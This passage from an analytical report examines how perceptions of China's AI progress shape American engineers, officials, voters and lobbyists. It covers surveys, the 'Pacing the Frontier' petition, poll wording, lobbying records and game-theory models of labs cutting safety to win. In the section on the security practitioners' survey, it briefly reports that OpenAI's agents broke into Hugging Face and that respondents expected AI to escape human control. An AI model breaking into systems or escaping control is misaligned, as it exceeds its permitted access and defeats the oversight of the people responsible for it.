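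Without an assumption about r, the replies barely limit what the true share could be. It would be under 1% if everyone who didn't reply to RAND disagreed with the 75%, and over 99% if they all agreed. The same calculation for the 68% in Zhang and colleagues' survey, which had a much higher response rate, gives a range from 12% to 94%. The true share is very unlikely to be near either end, but that is a judgment about engineers that doesn't come from the survey data.

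Aiken and colleagues tested for bias by removing the references to national defense from some of their invitations. The response rate didn't clearly change, which suggests that the topic didn't put people off. However, each trial mailing went to 300 people and drew between nine and 18 replies, so the test could only have detected a large difference. Zhang and colleagues compared the people who replied with those who didn't, and found that those who replied had less influential publications and were more likely to work at universities. Their survey is therefore a weaker guide to industry, where frontier labs now do most of the work that matters for a race.

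Low response rates are less of a problem for comparisons within a survey. Aiken and colleagues asked each respondent about an imaginary defense contract with a randomly assigned purpose. About 18 of 21 people were willing to work on an American disaster relief project, and 8 of 19 on a project to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Because of the random assignment, the difference isn't due to who chose to reply, though it could be larger or smaller among people who didn't. Even a small survey can also disprove a sweeping claim, such as that all AI engineers refuse to work with the military. But we can't use any of the three surveys to determine what percentage of American engineers feared China at the time, let alone now.

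### Interviews and a petition, 2025–26

More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed people much closer to the frontier, but asked fewer direct questions about China. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they spoke to 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more skeptical than those at frontier labs that such automation would lead to explosive growth.

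The interviews were about automation, but this belief also affects how much a lag matters. If AI progresses steadily, a country six months behind will have today's best technology in six months. But if AI systems start to do AI research themselves, the leader's systems could improve its next ones, and a six-month lead might grow without further effort. An engineer who expects this has a stronger reason to want to stay ahead of China, but also a stronger reason to want to slow down, because faster progress leaves less time to notice mistakes.

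In 2026, many lab employees publicly took the second view. On July 28 they released "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Senior people signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). A copy that GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from smaller groups. The total had passed 1,300 by September, when Fortune (2026) covered an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

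The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the letter's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The estimate is rough because the signatories include recruiters and salespeople, and some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind.

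The 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree. The petition gave people no way to say no, and some may have worried about their jobs or missed the email. Nearly a quarter of the signatories gave no name, so at least some of those who agreed did not want to do so in public. The signatures show that concern about a race is common among people who build frontier models, including some who run the companies, but not that most of them share it.

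### What lab staff write about China

Seventy of the signatories added public comments, and these are more informative than the signatures. They appeared 12 days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which many people took as a sign that China was closing the gap. None of the 70 comments mentions Kimi, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Three name China:

- Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate with each other fairly easily and saw "a geopolitical arms race with China" as the larger threat.
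- Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety and that the United States should work with it.
- Jeff Klingner, also a software engineer at Google, hoped that coordination would become possible once people in both countries saw that the others wanted to slow down too.

Zhao's comment expresses the most alarm of the three, but about what both sides might do. He compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists tested the atomic bomb although they had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and he expected rivalry to make people take similar risks with AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted this comparison and reported that American labs and policymakers also feared that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI.

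Six more comments describe competition between countries without naming China. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, comes closest to calling for speed. Moore wanted the United States to "maintain its edge in AI" and not slow down while its competitors advanced, and thought any slowdown would have to be international and enforceable. This leaves open whether the United States should give up part of its lead for safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed. Moore's position makes more sense if that lead is a few weeks, or if a competitor that is behind might suddenly speed up.

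Chang Sun, also of OpenAI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Sun wrote that if every lab and country moves as fast as possible "out of fear of what other actors will do," they will make dangerous trade-offs between speed and safety. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misaligned AI, expected margins for error to become "increasingly small under international competitive pressures" and suggested that an international slowdown, or even a ban, might be necessary soon.

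Nearly all of these comments about foreign rivals are predictions. The signatories who describe current pressure on safety work mostly blame something other than foreign rivals. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had seen the pace of AI put "pressure on labs to cut corners on safety." Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, had the impression that competition forced all the labs to do as little as possible about catastrophic risks. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. Grace Atwood, also at Anthropic, blamed commercial pressure. None of them mentions China, and their day-to-day competitors are mostly other American companies.

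This is modest evidence that domestic competition puts more pressure on safety work than the comparison with China does, though "competition" could include Chinese labs. The comments almost certainly understate support for speed, because engineers who think the West should go faster are unlikely to sign a statement about slowing down. The signatories may also care about China without mentioning it, since they were writing to the US government about the pace of AI in general.

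### Staff, executives and investors

Engineers, executives and investors have different motives and different powers, though people often quote them together as "Silicon Valley." Andreessen, who called R1 a Sputnik moment, invests in technology companies. Altman, who promised to bring releases forward, was replying to a competitor in front of his customers. Most of the staff who commented on the petition had little to gain from it, and some said they were not speaking for their employers.

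The difference in power between engineers and executives is at least as important. A research engineer who fears a race can argue for another week of tests, but a chief executive can postpone the release. Executives also have to consider their investors. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on optimism about AI, which makes slowing down expensive even for people outside the AI industry.

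The executives' views partly overlap with their employees'. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Amodei signed it 18 months after urging tighter chip controls to keep China behind. The two positions are consistent if he wants a longer lead so that American labs have room to slow down, but less so if Anthropic uses the lead only to build faster. Signing the petition doesn't commit the company to either course.

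### The question these answers leave open

None of the surveys, interviews or comments above shows whether news of a Chinese model has ever led an engineer to shorten, postpone or skip a safety test. CSET's question about foreign adversaries comes closest, because it links a perceived rival to something the respondent might do. But it was about willingness to work for the Pentagon, not care about safety, and people are not very good at predicting their own behavior.

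An engineer can have an opinion about China that doesn't affect their work. One engineer may believe that China is three weeks behind and still run every test because the safety framework requires it. Another may never think about China but drop a test because their manager has set an earlier release date. If the manager chose that date because of Kimi K3, the comparison with China has affected safety through an engineer who has no opinion on it. A survey of engineers' opinions would wrongly suggest that the comparison affected the first engineer's safety work, and would miss its effect on the second's.

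A more useful survey would ask employees how many months behind they think the best Chinese lab is, and what happened the last time their team changed a release date or test plan, who decided, and what reason they gave. It would ask the same questions about the nearest American rival. If both rivals had the same effect, the problem would be competition in general. If staff who overestimated China's progress cut more tests than staff who estimated it correctly, that would suggest the overestimate was distorting their decisions. People who had cut corners would have good reasons not to admit it, so the researchers would need to guarantee anonymity and check the answers against company records.

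### How officials and internet users read the DeepSeek chip

There is far more online discussion than interview material, but most of the people writing online are unidentified. Liu and Widder compared interpretations of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips in US government documents, articles from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Reddit posts and Zhihu posts, and identified the dominant interpretation in each collection. This method is good at revealing how interpretations differ, but it doesn't measure how many people hold each one.

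A US House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Liu and Widder describe the logic of the controls as circular, because the rules lead to a weaker chip, a Chinese lab does well with it, and officials treat that success as a reason for more rules. Xinhua accused Washington of trying to "strangle" Chinese industry and wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold Chinese AI back.

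R1 alone could not show which side was right about the chip controls. A good result on weaker chips is consistent with both views, and judging the controls would require knowing what DeepSeek could have built with better chips. Officials mostly interpreted the chip evidence to fit what their governments already believed. The same thing happened with computing power. R1 needed much less of it than many people had expected of a competitive model, which could as easily have been a reason to build fewer data centers. US officials argued instead that efficient Chinese models strengthened the case for more energy and faster construction.

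The Zhihu engineers who pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software, were also cheering for the company. Xinhua's triumphant articles left out this weakness. The Reddit users were interested in Nvidia's share price as investors, and their interest had little to do with who reaches AGI first.

Neither result shows what Western engineers think, because Zhihu's engineers write in Chinese on a Chinese site, and anyone can post on Reddit without giving a name or a job. Results from Reddit also depend on the forum. *Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek* (2026) covers 7,400 posts and 39,249 comments from a forum devoted to DeepSeek, written between January and May 2025. A computer program classed 47% of the posts as positive, 24% as negative and the rest as neutral. Users liked the model's performance and openness, and worried about censorship and privacy. They also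 often discussed whether it would run on their own computers.

People who join a forum about DeepSeek are more likely than most to be interested in it, so some enthusiasm is unsurprising. The program also measured tone using a list of words with positive or negative scores, without identifying what the writer was praising. A post that called ChatGPT wonderful and DeepSeek mediocre could easily have counted as positive.

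## Surveys and lobbying records: how the comparison reaches policymakers

Few officials who write AI policy test Chinese models themselves. They hear about Chinese progress from government testers, think tanks, journalists and companies, some of which have a stake in what the officials decide. The evidence on how these accounts affect policymakers comes from surveys of officials and advisers, polls of voters, and records of what companies have said about China when lobbying the government.

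### What the 61% figure measures

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, including former under secretaries and retired generals. About 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. IST found them through professional contacts and referrals from those contacts, so the group probably includes too many people who already worry about AI.

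The press release, Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), opens with the news that most of these experts see the risk of an AI catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. It puts the share at 61%. That figure comes from comparing the answers to two questions:

1. How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050?
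2. How much risk of catastrophe should society accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership?

For each question, respondents chose a range, such as 1% to under 5%. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both. Of these, 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, nine chose the same range, and 22 chose a lower one. So 34 of the 56 (61%) chose a range for the risk that was at least as high as the one for their limit.

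A person's risk estimate can exceed their limit either because they expect a lot of risk or because they tolerate very little. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and would accept less than 1% is over their limit, while someone who puts it at 15% and would accept 25% is under theirs. Low tolerance matters a good deal here, because 35% of respondents set their limit below 1%.

The nine people who chose the same range twice could be slightly above or below their limit. Without them, the share falls to 45%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, but their numbers don't support this. The calculation also leaves out the other 55 participants. Many of them were presumably too uncertain to set a limit, as about a quarter of respondents said they were. The 34 people at or above their limit are 31% of everyone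 who took part.

The press release leaves out the base of 56, which the full report gives. It also says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but in the full report, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave. The figure for DeepSeek's training cost had similarly lost its context by the time it reached Washington.

Even with the right base, the 61% doesn't show that these people would give up American leadership to be safer. The first question covers catastrophes from any country's AI, including a weapon that terrorists might build with a Chinese model. A respondent could put the risk at 10%, accept only 5%, and believe that a longer American lead would reduce the risk. Answers were much more evenly split than the headline suggests when IST asked directly about the balance between speed and safety, with 38% choosing "balanced," 32% favoring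 safety and 29% favoring speed.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, explain that analysts judge nuclear and other dangerous systems against risk limits that date back to the Cold War, but that governments have not agreed on one for AI. Each IST respondent therefore had to come up with their own limit, which may be why the answers ranged from under 1% to over 20%.

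The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and campaigns on the subject. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its head of AI and national security called the survey results "a wake up call for policymakers." The funder's advocacy is a reason to check the headline against the full report, but it doesn't make the answers wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specializes in collecting expert predictions, helped IST with the questions.

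The answers may also be out of date. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili's reminder that the survey closed just before it was reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Respondents might have given higher estimates of the risk a month later.

### Who checks what companies say

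The survey's 58 findings include no estimate of how far behind China is, so the survey can't show whether practitioners misjudge the lag, but it does suggest how they might. IST asked what the national security community most fails to understand about AI, and many respondents said the government lacks the skill to check what companies tell it. One described a "dependence on industry voices" with "no independent capacity for evaluation." Another thought policymakers were "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality." A third worried that companies could use this ignorance to put profit ahead of the public interest.

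Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say how many people wrote this, and the question invited complaints. Some respondents thought officials were years behind and underestimated AI, while others thought officials believed too much of the marketing.

The government is better equipped to assess Chinese models than these comments imply. For example, CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro found that it lagged much further behind American models than the company's own results had suggested. But CAISI's reports only help officials who read them, and CAISI doesn't test claims about how a proposed law would affect the American lead, which make up most of what lobbyists argue about.

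### An experiment on sounding tough

Advisers' public statements about China may also differ from their private views. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment that tested whether people in Washington exaggerate their hostility to China to protect their reputations. Michael Cerny and Rory Truex, both political scientists, surveyed 495 foreign policy professionals, most of them at think tanks. The questions were about China policy in general, not AI.

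Cerny and Truex told a random half of the people who began the survey that their answers were anonymous. They told the other half that the researchers could see their answers and asked them to type their names. If people feel pressure to sound tough, those who gave their names should give tougher answers.

Across the whole sample, respondents who gave their names mostly answered like those who didn't. They were somewhat more likely to call China an enemy, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Cerny and Truex had also predicted that junior staff would feel the most pressure, but the experiment didn't support this.

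The survey's last question was whether respondents or their colleagues had ever felt social pressure to express certain views on China. About 22%, or 108 people, said yes. Among these, those who had given their names answered more harshly than those who had not, by about a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. They were more likely to want to contain China quickly and to see its military modernization as a serious threat.

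This result is the study's most interesting, but also one of its least secure. Cerny and Truex call it exploratory. They made 42 comparisons, across 14 subgroups and three main outcomes, and about two would pass the usual test of significance even if giving a name had no effect on anyone. The question about pressure also came after people had typed in their names, so being identified could have changed who was willing to say yes.

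Some people quit when the survey asked for their names, and those with friendlier views of China were more likely to quit. Cerny and Truex argue that this hides part of the effect, presumably because the people most sensitive to pressure left before they could show it. The dropouts could also exaggerate the effect, because the remaining respondents would have tougher views on average even if nobody changed an answer. Only 6.3% of the people contacted completed the survey.

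But the small overall effect doesn't mean that public pressure is small, because typing a name into a form that only two academics will see only weakly reproduces the pressure of a congressional hearing. Of the 75 people who described an example, 60 described pressure to be harsher on China. One wrote that superiors at a think tank had suggested changes to make China look more threatening than the author believed it was. Pressure was about twice as common among the quarter of respondents with the mildest views (34%) as among the quarter with the harshest (16%).

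Cerny and Truex also interviewed 55 professionals and found that few admitted to lying about their views. More often, interviewees described their proposals in the language of threat to make them more persuasive, which the researchers call discourse mirroring. For example, an adviser who wants more money for university research might present it as a way to beat China. Even if the proposal is good, a listener will conclude that one more expert is alarmed about China. Cerny and Truex suggest in *Under Pressure*, a China Focus summary of the study, that people in Washington may overestimate how many of their colleagues want confrontation.

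Several interviewees rejected the idea that Washington suffers from groupthink, and the anonymous answers partly support them. After weighting for party, about 3% of respondents wanted the president to declare a new Cold War, and 78% wanted the United States to cooperate with China on shared concerns. Roughly a third agreed that the country had to contain China quickly to stay safe. One interviewee said there was agreement on the problem but not on what to do about it. If the same is true of AI, officials could all talk about a race with China while wanting quite different laws.

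### What voters say about the trade-off

Politicians can find a poll to support either side. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people that spring. Asked to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, 37% gave it a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6. Respondents were about as concerned about a Chinese lead.

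A year later, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules, even if that meant potentially giving up the lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more divided than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

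| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME (AI Policy Institute) | June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach," or "as fast as possible" to be first? | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose careful |
| Swartz (Change Research) | March 2025 | Should the United States keep its lead and slow China's AI? | Majority said yes |
| Swartz (Change Research) | March 2025 | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive? | Majority said yes |
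| RAND | Spring 2025 | How important is American leadership in AI? | 72% gave at least 6 out of 10 |
| Swartz (Change Research) | April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | Majority said yes |

The results can be explained without assuming that Americans changed their minds between 2025 and 2026, though they may have. In March 2025, Change Research asked the same voters both kinds of question in the same week, and majorities favored both keeping the lead and stricter rules. The questions differed in that RAND asked how much people want the lead, without mentioning a downside, while Change Research asked what they would risk for it. People can consider the lead important and still be unwilling to take serious risks for it.

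A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose that a voter puts a value on stricter rules and another on the lead, and has some idea of how likely the rules are to lose it. The voter should choose the rules if:

value of the rules > chance that the rules lose the lead × value of the lead

A voter might value the lead at 10 and the rules at 4. That voter would choose the rules if they thought there was a 30% chance that the rules would lose the lead (an expected loss of 3), but would choose the lead if they thought the chance was 50% (an expected loss of 5). RAND would record 10 out of 10 for the lead in both cases. In its 2026 poll, Change Research told voters only that the lead might "potentially" be lost, so each voter had to estimate the probability. If it had told them the rules would certainly hand the lead to China, it would probably have found less support for the rules.

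By contrast, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, worded its poll of 1,040 Americans in a way that favored the careful approach. It described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. This gave caution a national security benefit of its own, while the only stated benefit of speed was being the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME also reported that 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful models to adversaries such as China, so many voters evidently saw no contradiction between being tough on China and being careful at home.

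RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. It infers that this worry comes from general attitudes toward China. If so, telling voters exactly how far China is behind might not make them much more or less worried, though it could change how likely they think a particular rule is to make the US lose its lead.

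### The lobbying record, 2017 to 2025

Most politicians already think the lead matters, so in the terms of the model, a company that opposes a rule only needs to persuade them that the rule would lose the lead. In an article for Transformer, Yi-Ling Liu traces how companies have made this and similar arguments since 2017. The article draws on *When the Chips are Down*, a paper Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim.

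In the earliest episode, in 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to *New Yorker* reporting that the article cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

In April 2018, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of users' data. He said that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." A photographer also captured his private notes. If senators asked about splitting up Facebook, he planned to say that "break up strengthens Chinese companies," according to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023). The notes show that Facebook had prepared the China argument as a defense against antitrust law, which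 has little to do with AI.

China's actions soon cast doubt on part of that defense. Sheryl Sandberg, Zuckerberg's deputy, said in 2019 that Chinese companies were "not going to be broken up." The Chinese government then took tougher antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology companies. China also passed data protection laws, although companies had often described it as a place without such rules. The AI Now Institute considers those laws insufficient, but they contradict the idea that only American companies face restrictions.

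In 2021 a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former defense and intelligence officials made a similar case in a letter. *Politico* later reported that all twelve had ties to organizations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.

The same year, the National Security Commission on AI published its final report. Congress had created the commission, and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," and asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Schmidt then continued the work at a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Google and similar companies stood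 to gain from some of these proposals. But the commission also called the concentration of the AI industry in a few big firms a threat to American competitiveness, which suggests that its aim was not to help Google.

Defense contractors linked China to their own sales most directly. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War."

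In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their assembly members. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting in his message that it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

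In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan. The document mentions China more than 30 times, at least once in every policy proposal. The proposals include faster data center construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. Whatever the merits of the copyright change, writers and publishers who object to it end up arguing against national security. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

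Companies also use the comparison to ask for opposite things:

| Who | Request | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | No breakup, and few limits on facial recognition | Keeps its size and its products |
| Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Government contracts |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047 | Fewer duties for companies it invests in |
| OpenAI | Data centers and access to copyrighted text | Cheaper growth |
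| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | Sales to China |

Anthropic and Nvidia make conflicting arguments about chips. Anthropic argues that China will use American chips to catch up, while Nvidia argues that America wins by having the world depend on American technology. An official can't decide between them just by accepting that the United States must beat China, because the answer depends on facts about chips.

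### What the record can prove

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the race framing as "a critical asset for US AI firms." The lobbying record partly supports this. It shows who used the argument, when, and what they stood to gain, but not that the argument changed a vote. Several episodes suggest that it sometimes failed. The intelligence official didn't believe Altman. President Biden's July 2021 order on competition rejected the idea of tolerating American monopolies to counter foreign ones. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite hearing the warnings about China.

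Newsom's veto is the closest that campaign has come to a success, but he gave another reason for it. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, so the veto doesn't show how much the China argument mattered, if it mattered at all. Finding out would require private correspondence or interviews with Newsom's staff.

There is better evidence that the comparison shaped chip policy. The commission asked for tighter controls in 2021, and the Biden administration introduced broad ones in October 2022. People who had worked at the commission and at CSET helped write them. Axios reporters who spoke to Biden's senior officials concluded that the administration planned all its AI decisions around stopping China from getting ahead. But the controls cost Nvidia sales, and the trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted making them stricter. So in the clearest case of the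 comparison influencing policy, much of the industry didn't get what it wanted.

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Many people in Washington seem to believe this. To test it, researchers could collect a few hundred requests that companies made to Congress, including ones that failed, and compare the success rates of those that mentioned China and those that did not. Lobbyists probably save the argument for issues where it is likely to work, so researchers would have to account for that. OpenAI's submission would not help with this comparison, because OpenAI mentions China in every request.

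### Whether interested parties can be right

A company's motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. Andreessen Horowitz had money at stake in SB 1047, but its claim that the bill would help China could still have been right. Judging that claim requires estimating what the bill would have done.

Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. If a testing rule had delayed every American release by six weeks, the public lead would have shrunk to about five and a half months and stayed there, because the delay would not have accumulated from one model to the next. Opponents could reply that legal risk also drives away investors and engineers, which would slow research and make the loss grow every year. That is a serious objection, but a lobbyist who makes it should be able to say roughly how much slower research would get, and the phrase "let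 China take the lead" gives no such estimate.

People who sincerely fear a Chinese lead have a good answer to the charge of self-interest. Many of them held this fear before they could profit from it, and some have acted on it in ways that happen to be profitable. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay about the contest with China in 2024 and shortly afterward started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. He could have written the essay to advertise the fund, but the investments are also consistent with sincere belief, because someone who really expected a trillion-dollar rush to build AI would want to own those companies.

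The concern is also common among people with no AI products to sell. In the IST survey, 72% ranked hostile use of AI, such as for biological or cyber weapons, among the three greatest AI threats to the United States, and practitioners' top military worries included losing American technological superiority to an adversary's AI. Transformer concedes that some advocates of the race narrative are "true believers with legitimate concerns." A person can believe that China would misuse a lead and still support SB 1047.

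Positions that go against a person's interests are better evidence of sincerity than statements of concern. Schmidt's commission, for example, criticized the dominance of big technology companies. Amodei's signature on the petition to prepare for slowing AI down may be another example, depending on what Anthropic does next. But nearly every company in the lobbying record used China to argue for something it would have wanted even if China had no AI industry, so officials have good reason to ask for separate evidence before acting on those companies' claims.

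The same caution applies to critics of the race narrative. The AI Now Institute wants stricter regulation of big technology companies, and the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute campaign for slower or more careful development. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that works on global catastrophic risks. Under its old name, it also gave OpenAI $30 million and funded CSET and RAND, whose researchers helped persuade the Biden administration that China must not reach AGI first.

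## Mathematical models: when a close rival makes a developer cut safety

Lobbyists, campaigners and lab staff often say that a close rival pressures developers to cut safety, but few say by how much. Game theorists have tried to calculate this. They describe a race in a few equations, assume that each developer does whatever serves it best, and work out how careful each would be. These models don't prove anything about how real labs behave, but they help identify which facts about a rival should matter to a lab and what harm could result from getting those facts wrong.

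### A race in which everyone knows the score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the safety levels the losing teams chose.

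Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if it wins and its AI works
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an e of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader's choice of safety follows in four steps:

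1. If the leader chooses s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − D, because it has to make up for its lower capability.
2. If it goes just below that level, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − D. Its expected payoff is therefore about s − D.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Cutting safety to win is worth it only if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

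The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, so it chooses:

s = D ÷ e, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1, which would give it a payoff of about 0.1. It already expects 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from losing, so it gains nothing by trying to win. It never overtakes the leader, but the possibility that it could makes the leader halve its safety level.

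D measures the lead in safety rather than months. With a lead of 0.4, a leader that took 40% of all possible precautions would tie with a rival that took none. To convert months into D, a lab would need to know how long complete safety takes. If it took 15 months, a six-month lead would be 0.4 and a three-month lead 0.2. Nobody knows the real figure, or whether complete safety is possible.

### Misjudging the lead

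Armstrong and colleagues do not model mistakes about the size of the lead, but their formula can easily include them. If enmity is 0.8 and the true lead is 0.4, a leader that believes its lead is only 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 instead of 0.5. This raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75% and gains the leader nothing, since it would have won anyway. On the 15-month assumption, such a lab is six months ahead but thinks it is three months ahead. The published estimates of the lead from late 2026 differ by at least three months.

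If the leader instead overestimates its lead, believing it is 0.4 when it is really 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. A rival that knows the true lead and can see the leader's choice then wins with a safety level just under 0.3. It has good reason to, because winning is worth nearly 0.3 to it and losing only 0.1. The error mainly changes who wins. The risk of disaster is just over 70%, slightly less than the 75% it would have been if the leader had judged its lead correctly.

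| True lead | Believed lead | Winner | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Leader | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Leader | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Rival | just over 70% | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Underestimating the lead hurts both sides, while overestimating it hurts only the leader. Even so, a selfish leader shouldn't plan for the closest possible rival if it thinks the rival is probably further back. If the leader knows only that its lead is either 0.2 or 0.4, a safety level of 0.25 gives it a payoff of 0.25 either way. A level of 0.5 gives it 0.5 if the lead is large and 0.06 if it is small, which is better on average as long as the chance of the large lead is above about 43%.

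The leader can also misjudge its rival's hostility. The enmity in the formula is the rival's, because the rival decides whether to cut its safety and overtake. If the lead is 0.4 and the rival's enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.8. If it wrongly believes the enmity is 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 50%. So a lab could know exactly how many months ahead it is and still take too many risks because it overestimates Beijing's hostility.

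Both errors are likely in practice. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals will probably disagree about who is stronger. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one country considers sensible hedging can look like aggression to another.

### When revealing capabilities helps

If mistakes about the lead are so costly, it would seem best for everyone to publish what they can do. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more knowledge often makes the race more dangerous. They compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's. Capabilities are random, anywhere from zero to some maximum. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

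| What teams know | Enmity 0.8, capabilities up to 1 | Enmity 1, capabilities up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 58.7% | 41.7% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is strong or weak has less reason to cut safety. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones cut safety, and a disaster becomes likely when all of them happen to be weak. When they also know their rivals' strength, the danger comes from close races instead. Real labs know roughly how good their own models are, so complete ignorance isn't an option for them. The two columns differ on whether it is safer for them to know their rivals' strength too.

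Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain much of this by adding luck. In their version, the team with the higher score doesn't always win:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × advantage in score))

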